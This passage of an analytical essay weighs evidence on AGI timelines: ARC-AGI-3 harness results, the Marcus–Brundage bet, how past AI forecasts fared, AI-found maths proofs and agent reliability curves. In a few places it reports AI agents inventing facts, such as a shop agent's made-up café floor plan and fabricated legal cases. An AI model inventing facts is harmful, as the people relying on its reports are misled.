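| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Newer models at first scored no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, less than the older Opus 4.6. Four months later, Astra scored 62.7%, and 99.9% with a different set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

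The two set-ups differ in what they keep from the model's earlier turns. A program called a harness sends each game screen to the model and the model's move back to the game. When OpenAI looked into Sol's low score in July, it found that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

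OpenAI changed two settings to keep Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise old material instead of deleting it (called compaction). Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now reports results for both arrangements. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. Its "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own methods for managing memory, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The adapter affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off, 34 points above its best result without the adapter.

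In the standard harness, Astra did worse with a little reasoning (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). Perhaps a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which the harness keeps.

The standard figure is the right one for comparing models. Under the same restrictions, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra, a very large gain between successive models. Many reports, including one by The Next Web, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% and so counted the change of harness as an improvement in the model.

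The adapter makes the comparison between AI and people fairer, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Someone who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would probably play badly too. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness. That is a reasonable requirement for AGI, but it is stricter than what the human testers faced. Even with the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on the harder games, which is above OpenAI's estimate for the average person on the easier ones.

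Developers could abuse this freedom by building a harness that plays the games for the model. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings that every customer can use and rejects anything made for the benchmark. The foundation's tests support this rule. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. By the end of July, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* listed a self-reported 100% on the public games for a specially designed system. Such results partly measure the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

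Astra also learned the games efficiently. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games, but found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept track of each game in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order.

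People are still much cheaper. The foundation paid its testers about $13 per game before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games.

ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, follow fixed rules and always have a way to win. Running a shop doesn't guarantee a way to succeed, and the shop in San Francisco shows how badly an agent can do when it has no feedback on whether its whole plan is wrong. The result is still strong evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have practised, unless OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. Testing on private games makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

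### Pictures and invented facts

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence of how well models read images, because they receive each screen as text, while people see it in colour. *Pokémon FireRed* provides better evidence, since OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol completed it using only images of the screen. Luna, meanwhile, keeps misreading photographs of the San Francisco shop. These are different models, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the gap makes sense because a game draws the same object the same way each time, whereas photographs of a shop floor vary with the light, the angle and the objects lying around.

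AI systems also still invent facts, as Mona did with the café's floor plan. One case can't show how common the problem is, and the rate depends on the subject and on whether the model can look things up. Even when invented facts are rare, somebody has to check everything to find them, as with a wrong amount in an expense claim.

### Household chores

Robots do best in places that people have arranged for them. In November 2026, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 had sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. That rate is useful in a factory, where the parts are familiar and a worker can deal with the occasional failure.

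A 96% success rate on each step would be poor for a household chore. Folding a basket of laundry means picking up one soft, tangled item after another and making several folds in each. A robot with that success rate on each of 20 steps, and no way to correct its mistakes, would finish the whole job only 44% of the time. Clothes are also harder to handle than rigid parts, and every home is different. Erdil predicts that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027, which implies that he doesn't think they can do so yet. Brooks's very low estimate of how productive humanoids are suggests that they are still far from that level.

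The definitions that Amodei, Musk, the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project use don't require AI to do household chores. As worded, AI Impacts' two milestones do include chores, and Metaculus's "general" AI has to assemble a model car, which takes some of the same dexterity. Anyone using one of these stricter definitions has to forecast progress in robotics as well as in language models, and success on a computer game does little to help predict the robotics.

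### The ten challenges

Marcus and Brundage also left physical tasks out of their bet because they didn't want it to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, so they dropped one of Marcus's earlier challenges, cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks that remained in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage regard four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most capable people can do.

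| Task | Public evidence by December 2026 | State of the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and explain the plot and characters | Needs a judged trial with unseen films | Open |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Needs a judged trial with unseen novels | Open |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventions | AI still makes things up | Probably not met |
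| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3; a win in *Slay the Spire 2* | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Fable 5 met every criterion on 14.2% of a set of legal tasks | Probably not met |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents complete very large software tasks that are easy to check, but not reliably | Partly met |
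| Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction | No accepted example | Not met |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No accepted example | Not met |
| Make Nobel-level discoveries with little or no human help | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with a mathematician | Disputable |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | The same proof, checked in Lean | Probably close |

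The case for the video game challenge is the strongest. OpenAI cites a run in which Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after Sol's training data ends. The game is a sequel, so Sol could have learned a lot from the first one, but nobody could have practised on ARC-AGI-3's private games. However, "almost any" game is a broad requirement, and Erdil expects AI to be able to beat every game on Steam only in 2027.

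In mathematics, Claude works with computer-checked proofs at a very large scale. The challenge differs slightly because the AI must translate other people's proofs. Marcus and Brundage suggest testing it on 20 papers from different areas and requiring success on all 20. A system that managed each paper 95% of the time would usually fail, as it would on a 20-part office project. On discovery, Claude worked with a mathematician on the Riemann hypothesis, and the judges would have to decide how much he contributed.

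The creative writing challenges look furthest from being met, although they are also the hardest to judge. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forum post, proposes an easier test, in which AI must turn a one-paragraph request into either a text adventure with ten hours of play that matches an admired existing game or an excellent visual novel. The post says current systems clearly can't do this. That reflects one person's taste, but it agrees with Marcus's view that AI can't write prize-winning books.

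Marcus's count of "approximately zero" was therefore defensible when he published it on 2 September, if a task counts as solved only when AI meets all its conditions. But ARC Prize published Astra's result the next day, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis became public in November. The count now understates how close AI is, since two of the ten challenges look nearly met and two more are at least partly met or open to argument.

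The bet also requires less than his word "solved" suggests. The judges have to decide whether a task is technically feasible by the end of 2027, using roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They may count a task even if nobody has tried it because it has no commercial value. The same system doesn't have to do all ten tasks without adjustment, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

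Brundage's bet is still difficult to win. AI can fail only two of the tasks, so if it can't write the books or the screenplays, it has to manage all eight others, including writing the obituaries and the legal briefs without inventing anything. In early January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance, though that forecast is too old to be much use now. At his stakes, he needs a better than 91% chance of winning to expect a profit, and that estimate still looks much too high.

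### How long the failures have lasted

The table uses the closest available comparison with people. The last four rows have no common score, so their place is based on individual cases and the judgements above.

| State in December 2026 | Task | People | Early AI result | Latest AI result | Length of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed within a year | New ARC-AGI-3 games, with the developer's memory settings | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.50% (March 2026, standard harness) | 99.9% (September 2026) | Under six months |
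| Closed more slowly | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | People solved every puzzle | Under 5% (spring 2025) | 90.4% (July 2026) | At most 16 months |
| Closed more slowly | ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | About 30 seconds per puzzle | About 20% (2020) | 97.5% (July 2026) | About five years until the first breakthrough |
| Shrinking | New ARC-AGI-3 games, with only the model's own notes | At least two of ten testers finished each game | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Nine months so far |
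| Shrinking | Freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index | Freelancers finished all of them | 2.5% (October 2025) | 21.25% (October 2026) | Over a year so far |
| Persisting | Writing without invented facts | Careful writers manage it | No common score | Still unreliable | Since the first chatbots |
| Persisting | Understanding photographs of a cluttered room | Easy for most adults | No common score | Luna's repeated mistakes | Unknown |
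| Persisting | Household chores by robot | Routine for most adults | No common score | 96% at sorting parts, but in a factory | Decades |
| Persisting | Prize-level books and screenplays | A few exceptional writers | No common score | No accepted example | Since at least December 2024, when the bet began |

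## How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Marcus and Brundage's bet won't be settled for another year, but many older forecasts about AI can already be checked. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored a range of them in October 2026. He found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company heads were the only group that mostly expected progress too soon. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

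### Benchmarks and revenue

Todd predicted faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. In August 2025, he expected AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, to reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, the best score was 94%.

The table compares more forecasts with what happened. The programming forecast comes from a LEAP survey from November and December 2025, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The end-of-2025 forecasts for FrontierMath, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified come from a separate survey, reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The rest are Todd's figures.

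| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 | Much too slow |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% (survey median) | 40.7% | Right |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 14% (median LEAP expert) | 33% or 53% by about the end of 2025 | Much too slow |
| Cybench (computer security), end of 2025 | 62% (survey median) | 82% | Too slow |
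| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), end of 2025 | 88% (survey median) | 80.9% | Slightly too fast |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 | Too slow |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion a year (superforecasters) | $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Too slow |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Too slow |

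The sources agree on the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 but not on the LiveCodeBench Pro score, which the institute puts at 33% (for GPT-5.2) and Todd at 53%. Both figures are at least as high as the experts had expected for the end of 2030. But the experts' error was smaller than it looks in percentages. According to a note under the institute's article, the hard set had only 15 problems, so the experts' 14% meant about two problems and GPT-5.2's 33% meant five. The problems also change over time and the best score on any set counts, so a lucky result on one set could determine how the forecast question is resolved.

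Todd's revenue figures are consistent with other evidence, since Anthropic alone was already taking in revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year in May. His own forecast of a six-hour 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 may be hard to score because METR has too few long tasks.

The survey that Epoch AI reviewed is evidence against the claim about "almost everyone", because it shows that some forecasters anticipated the pace of progress in 2025. Its respondents were nearly exact on FrontierMath and slightly too optimistic about software repairs. They expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025, whereas Todd expected only 32% a year later.

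The results of older forecasts are consistent with Todd's review, however. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about many future events. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three widely used benchmarks, the superforecasters again by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

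Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

To see how large this second mistake can become, suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 2% to 7.5% in a year. One forecaster expects it to gain another 5.5 points each year. Another expects the odds of solving a problem (successes divided by failures) to quadruple again each year, as they just did.

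| Forecaster's assumption | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of points each year | 2% | 7.5% | 13% | 19% | 24% |
| Odds multiply by four each year | 2% | 7.5% | 25% | 57% | 84% |

The two forecasters agree about everything that has happened so far, and by the fourth year they are 60 points apart.

### The mathematics surprise

The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054, according to Todd. OpenAI claimed such a result on 8 September 2026, about 28 years before the median forecast. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The LEAP panel came closer, partly because its question was easier. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that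 the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve a prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

The 2054 date is also hard to reconcile with the survey's headline date of 2042 for machines that can do every task. Machines could in principle surpass all mathematicians and still fail on the problems that mathematicians can't solve, but the mismatch is another sign that many respondents had no worked-out view.

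The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time. The announcement came with a written paper and a version of the proof in Lean. About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the computing cost at roughly $6 million to $10 million.

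Outside mathematicians have checked the Lean code much more thoroughly than the 166-page paper, which several of them found nearly unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the code ran as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. But Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. A person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains.

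On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, had not accepted the proof when International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* appeared in September. Todd expects formal validation to take perhaps several years. The result is probably correct but has not yet been officially accepted.

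The survey's date would look far too late even if this proof failed. In October OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and released 372 groups of results. Nearly all came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. In November a committee of five physicists chosen by OpenAI accepted a proof of the first half of another prize problem, on Yang–Mills theory. They confirmed that the Lean code addressed the right problem but said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* also quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who guesses that the second half is "pretty far off".

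Reports conflict on whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been verified. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the proof. Three days later, the same newspaper wrote that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the statement in Lean matches the actual hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98% or 99% sure the proof was right.

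These results were surprising partly because human mathematicians had nearly reached some of them, which AI researchers who didn't follow these fields had no way to know in 2024. Martin Hairer of EPFL, a university in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem solved. On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpoge chose the approach before Claude "far outpaced" him.

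A few people did expect fast progress. In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy reasoned that computers had passed people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, so they should pass them at proving theorems by 2030. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that mathematicians took this for a joke because it relied on two data points, and calls the estimate conservative in hindsight. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made a similar forecast in July 2025, which Marcus called "pure fantasy". Two data points are still weak grounds for a forecast, but Szegedy's success shows that researchers could have taken an early date seriously if they had looked at the trend instead of at how hard the problems seemed.

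### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* gave a date for each development in its scenario, so its authors could later compare the scenario's pace with that of actual events. The AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 its estimate had risen to 70% to 90%, which in Todd's view makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts.

The scenario was published in April 2025. A milestone it places two years later would arrive in April 2027 if progress kept to the scenario's pace. At 65% of that pace, the milestone would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028. At 70% to 90%, it would arrive between the summer of 2027 and February 2028.

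These single figures don't show how much the scenario's parts differed in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Since revenue grew so much faster than predicted, other developments must have happened more slowly than predicted. The authors graded their own work, although a grade below 100% is not favorable to them.

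The scenario's authors had median forecasts later than its timeline, so events can move more slowly than the scenario without those forecasts being too early.

### Radiologists, code and agents at work

Some forecasts expected AI to progress much faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known forecasts and had settled five by September. Only one came true, when the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky won a bet with Christiano that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The four that failed include Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

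The oldest failed forecast dates from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. These figures show that his advice was bad, but they don't measure how well software reads scans, so they can't settle his prediction about deep learning.

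Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. In mid-2026 Claude wrote about 80% of the code at his company, which presumably uses it more than most companies do. The forecast was a clear but fairly small miss, which fits Todd's rule that company heads' dates tend to slip by up to a year. Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 is vaguer. In October 2025 the best agent could do only 2.5% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index well enough for a client, so few employers could have used one as a member of staff.

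The ledger's success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the ledger deliberately covers "the loudest public predictions about AI". People repeat extreme forecasts more, and extreme forecasts are more often wrong.

### Why both records can be right

A benchmark tests one part of a job, but an employer who wants to replace a worker needs software that can do all of it. Besides reading scans, a radiologist discusses cases with other doctors, decides which further scans a patient needs and takes responsibility for mistakes. A hospital could still need radiologists even if software read every scan better than a person. If the software made scans cheaper, doctors might order more of them and the hospital might need more staff.

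Outside the laboratory, however, revenue and the share of tasks done with AI's help both grew more than most forecasters expected. The forecasts that were too fast were mainly those that predicted AI would take over whole jobs. Revenue can grow without that, since a company can buy AI for its programmers and keep them all.

The two sets of forecasts also came largely from different people. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and they were right. The predictions that jobs would vanish and AI colleagues would arrive came from prominent individuals, some of whom were selling AI. A cautious forecaster who distrusted all of these predictions would have forecast employment accurately but AI's performance in mathematics poorly.

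### Forecasters who move together

Forecasters' revisions can reveal mistakes before anyone knows when AGI will arrive. In FutureSearch's comparison, most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Amodei, the Metaculus community and Peter Wildeford joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in moving their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Forecasters moved back towards earlier dates in the first months of 2026. The comparison's author links the three periods to the companies that dominated them: OpenAI, with ChatGPT, in the first; xAI, Meta and Google in the second; and Anthropic in the third.

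Forecasters can be reasonable to revise their estimates in the same direction, because they all see the same new models. It becomes a problem when a forecaster can tell in advance which way their next revision will go. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, but thinks next year's news has a 70% chance of raising that estimate to 40% and a 30% chance of lowering it to 20%. Their expected estimate next year is 34% (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20%), so they already have reason to say 34% today.

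This rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. A median drifts later whenever a year passes without AGI, as it did for Metaculus's weaker question, so part of the movement in 2025 may have been harmless. The shift back to earlier dates is harder to justify. It suggests that forecasters gave too much weight to recent months, first when progress seemed slow and then when Anthropic's models impressed them.

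Kokotajlo moved his date later twice in 2025 after publishing *AI 2027*, then earlier in April, August and November 2026. If each of those five moves had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of at most one change of direction would be 31%, so his history alone is weak evidence that he tends to keep revising in the same direction.

His latest revision also shows how one source can shift many forecasts at once. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all", and calls METR's report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic removed the most important data from the published version. Outsiders who changed their dates because of the report had to trust a conclusion they couldn't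 check, so their agreement is little extra evidence for it.

### What a two-year record says about AGI

A good score on these questions is only weak evidence that someone's date for AGI is right. Most of the questions cover less than two years and concern mathematics, programming or money, and none tests whether AI can run a shop for a year. The questions are also not independent. Better reasoning models raised the scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro and produced the new proofs, so a forecaster who foresaw that one development could do well on several questions.

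AI progressed unusually fast in 2025 and 2026, so anyone who always guesses high would score well over those years, but they would score badly if spending on chips stopped growing. Company heads are usually optimistic, which is partly why they came close in Todd's comparison.

The choice of questions can also make forecasters look too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote LEAP's questions, and people who write benchmark questions tend to choose tests on which AI still does badly. A score near zero can surprise people far more by rising than by falling. Todd chose which of his own forecasts to revisit, and he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so a review that finds everyone too slow supports his argument. He does report where he may have been too fast, including a forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026.

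Skill at one type of forecasting question may not carry over to another. AI forecasting systems now equal the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when the institute tested such systems about a year ago on conditional questions (what will happen if something else does), they did significantly worse. Human forecasters may have a similar weakness, which could affect the many AGI forecasts that are conditional.

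## How much a missed date or a failed task should change a forecast

The invented forecaster in the opening section gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026. When the year ends without it, the probabilities of the remaining outcomes add up to only 90%, so the forecaster divides each one by 0.9 to bring the total back to 100%.

| Period | Chance at the start of 2026 | Chance after a year without AGI |
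|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 0% |
| 2027 | 15% | 16.7% |
| 2028 | 15% | 16.7% |
| 2029 | 10% | 11.1% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 40% | 44.4% |
| Later or never | 10% | 11.1% |

The chance of AGI by the end of 2029 falls only slightly, from 50% to 44%. But if the chance for 2030 to 2050 is spread evenly, each of those years adds only about two percentage points, so the median moves from the end of 2029 to about August 2032. The chance of arrival by a fixed year is therefore a better guide than the median to how much an opinion has changed.

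A missed date should reduce trust in a confident forecast far more than in a cautious one. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, another gave it 90%, and an employer trusted both equally. A year without AGI was nine times as likely under the first forecast, so after such a year the employer should give the second forecaster only a 10% chance of having the right model. Musk's "probably" for the end of 2025 came closest to this kind of confident forecast. Amodei's "as early as 2026" had no probability attached, so it would have earned him little credit even if powerful AI had arrived that year.

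Dividing by 0.9 is correct only if the forecaster learned nothing else during the year, and 2026 brought plenty of other news. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a METR employee, reports that software engineering forecasts made on 14 January looked "much too conservative" only a month later. In March, Christiano wrote that the world was at about the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, presumably meaning the fast end. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* quotes him as adding that "we no longer have strong quantitative indicators that transformative AI isn't coming soon". In November, when 2026 was almost over, Kokotajlo moved his forecast to an earlier date. That is consistent as long as the year's other news outweighed the fact that AGI had not arrived.

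### The argument from everyday errors

Many sceptics give more weight to AI systems' mistakes than to missed dates. A chatbot may say that an event in 2025 caused something in 2024, a mistake no competent adult would make. The sceptics conclude that the model recombines memorised text and doesn't really understand causes. High exam scores don't change their minds, because memory helps in exams and companies can pay people to write training examples that fix each embarrassing error. If models lack understanding and making them larger doesn't provide it, AGI will require a new discovery.

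This is a good argument against the claim that AGI already exists, at least if AGI must be as reliable as a person. It is a much weaker argument about 2030, because it assumes that today's failures will last. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* cited ARC-AGI-2 when models could solve almost none of its puzzles, and suggested that progress on such tasks might be slower than on software. That was a reasonable guess, but within 16 months a model scored 90.4%. Sceptics can reply that companies had trained on similar puzzles. That reply is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because its designers tried to make such practice useless and models still beat its games even faster.

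The sceptics are right that some failures have lasted. Models still invent facts, and robots still can't do the laundry at a useful speed. But people also look for failures and share the funniest ones. With so many people looking, somebody would probably find a ridiculous mistake even shortly before AGI arrived, and perhaps shortly afterwards too.

### Putting numbers on a failure

Bayes' rule shows how much a failure should count. Let *a* be the chance of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by 2030, and *b* the chance of seeing it if AGI doesn't. Then:

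new chance = old chance × *a* ÷ (old chance × *a* + (1 − old chance) × *b*)

Suppose a forecaster starts at 40% and sees a model fail at an easy task. Such failures are common in both cases, so the forecaster sets *a* at 80% and *b* at 95%. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if AGI comes by 2030 | Chance of seeing it if not | New chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
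| A failure today | 80% | 95% | 36% |
| A failure today that persists for two more years | 30% | 80% | 20% |
| A failure today that disappears within two years | 50% | 15% | 69% |

The failure alone lowers the forecast by four points, to 36%. Whether it persists over the next two years matters far more. The forecast would fall to 20% if the failure persists and rise to 69% if it is fixed, even before the forecaster allows for AGI not having arrived in that time. The forecaster can't know the outcome in advance, but on these numbers the failure has about a two in three chance of persisting. The average of 20% and 69%, weighted by those chances, is again 36%.

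The 69% would be too high for most benchmarks. If companies can train directly on a type of puzzle, the failure will probably disappear whether or not AGI is near. If the chance of it disappearing is 70% when AGI is near and 60% when it isn't, its disappearance raises a 40% forecast only to 44%. A failure is more informative when nobody can easily train it away, as with choosing sensible stock for a shop.

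If ten failures all come from one weakness, such as difficulty interpreting images, they should count roughly as one piece of evidence, and the forecast should fall from 40% to near 36%. Applying the first row's ratio ten times, as if the failures were independent, would lower it to 11%.

The same reasoning applies to successes. Wiblin was impressed that METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, but he had expected it to, so he didn't change his forecast.

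The speed at which a gap closes is therefore better evidence than its size, since a model may go from 3% to 90% in a year or stay at 80%. That speed can be hard to see when a test gives credit only for complete success. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* warns that ability at work such as proposing research ideas may build up unnoticed and then appear suddenly. Its author has been building benchmarks that measure partial progress on such work. Until more of these exist, a flat score near zero is only weak evidence that nothing is improving.

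### From 50% success to 99%

An employer who wants to leave an agent alone with a task usually needs it to succeed much more often than half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert one success rate into another. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. If *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

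success = 2^(−*t* ÷ *T*)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls *T* the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 16-hour horizon completes half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of all 32-hour tasks. The formula makes sense if a task is a chain of steps that must all go right and the agent rarely recovers from a mistake.

The longest task an agent can do at a required success rate is *T* × log₂(1 ÷ success rate). The last column of the table shows how long that length would take to reach 16 hours if horizons kept doubling every four months.

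| Required success rate | Longest task when *T* is 16 hours | Wait until it reaches 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | None |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 7 months |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 24 months |
| 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 38 months |

So an agent that often completes two days' work may be too unreliable to leave alone for half an hour. But the table also shows that, if the trend holds, an agent's success rate on the same task would rise from 50% to 99% in about two years.

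Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, but the measured figure is about 3.1. The formula also overestimates the 80% horizons of earlier models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while the formula makes them only about three times shorter.

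Hamilton (2026) got a better fit with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

success = 2^(−(*t* ÷ *T*)^*κ*)

When *κ* (kappa) is 1, this is Ord's formula. When it is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has not failed in the first few hours will probably finish. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He puts the typical value for AI at about 0.6. With a 16-hour horizon, that gives an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, a little below the measured one, and a 99% horizon of 50 seconds.

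So the 99% horizon could be 14 minutes or less than one minute. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, and Ord says it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". The choice of curve matters less near a 50% success rate. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that, on a set of mathematical puzzles, Ord's formula and METR's curve ranked models in much the same order and gave similar 50% horizons.

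Better statistics can't fix the problem at 99% without better data. One of the original paper's main authors estimated in a January post for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length. Almost all of them would have to be free of errors. If errors in the test made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

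Even the 80% horizon depends on how the chance of success is defined. Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length from the average chance across all tasks of that length, which a few very hard tasks pull down. Moss's analysis of a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5 gave a horizon of about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second. METR's published figure was 42 minutes.

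### Whether agents recover during a task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that Hamilton's curve can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls as it works on a task. The same curve appears if every task has a constant failure rate and some tasks are harder than others. A falling rate would be good news for anyone hoping to give agents long projects, since it could mean that the agents notice and repair their mistakes.

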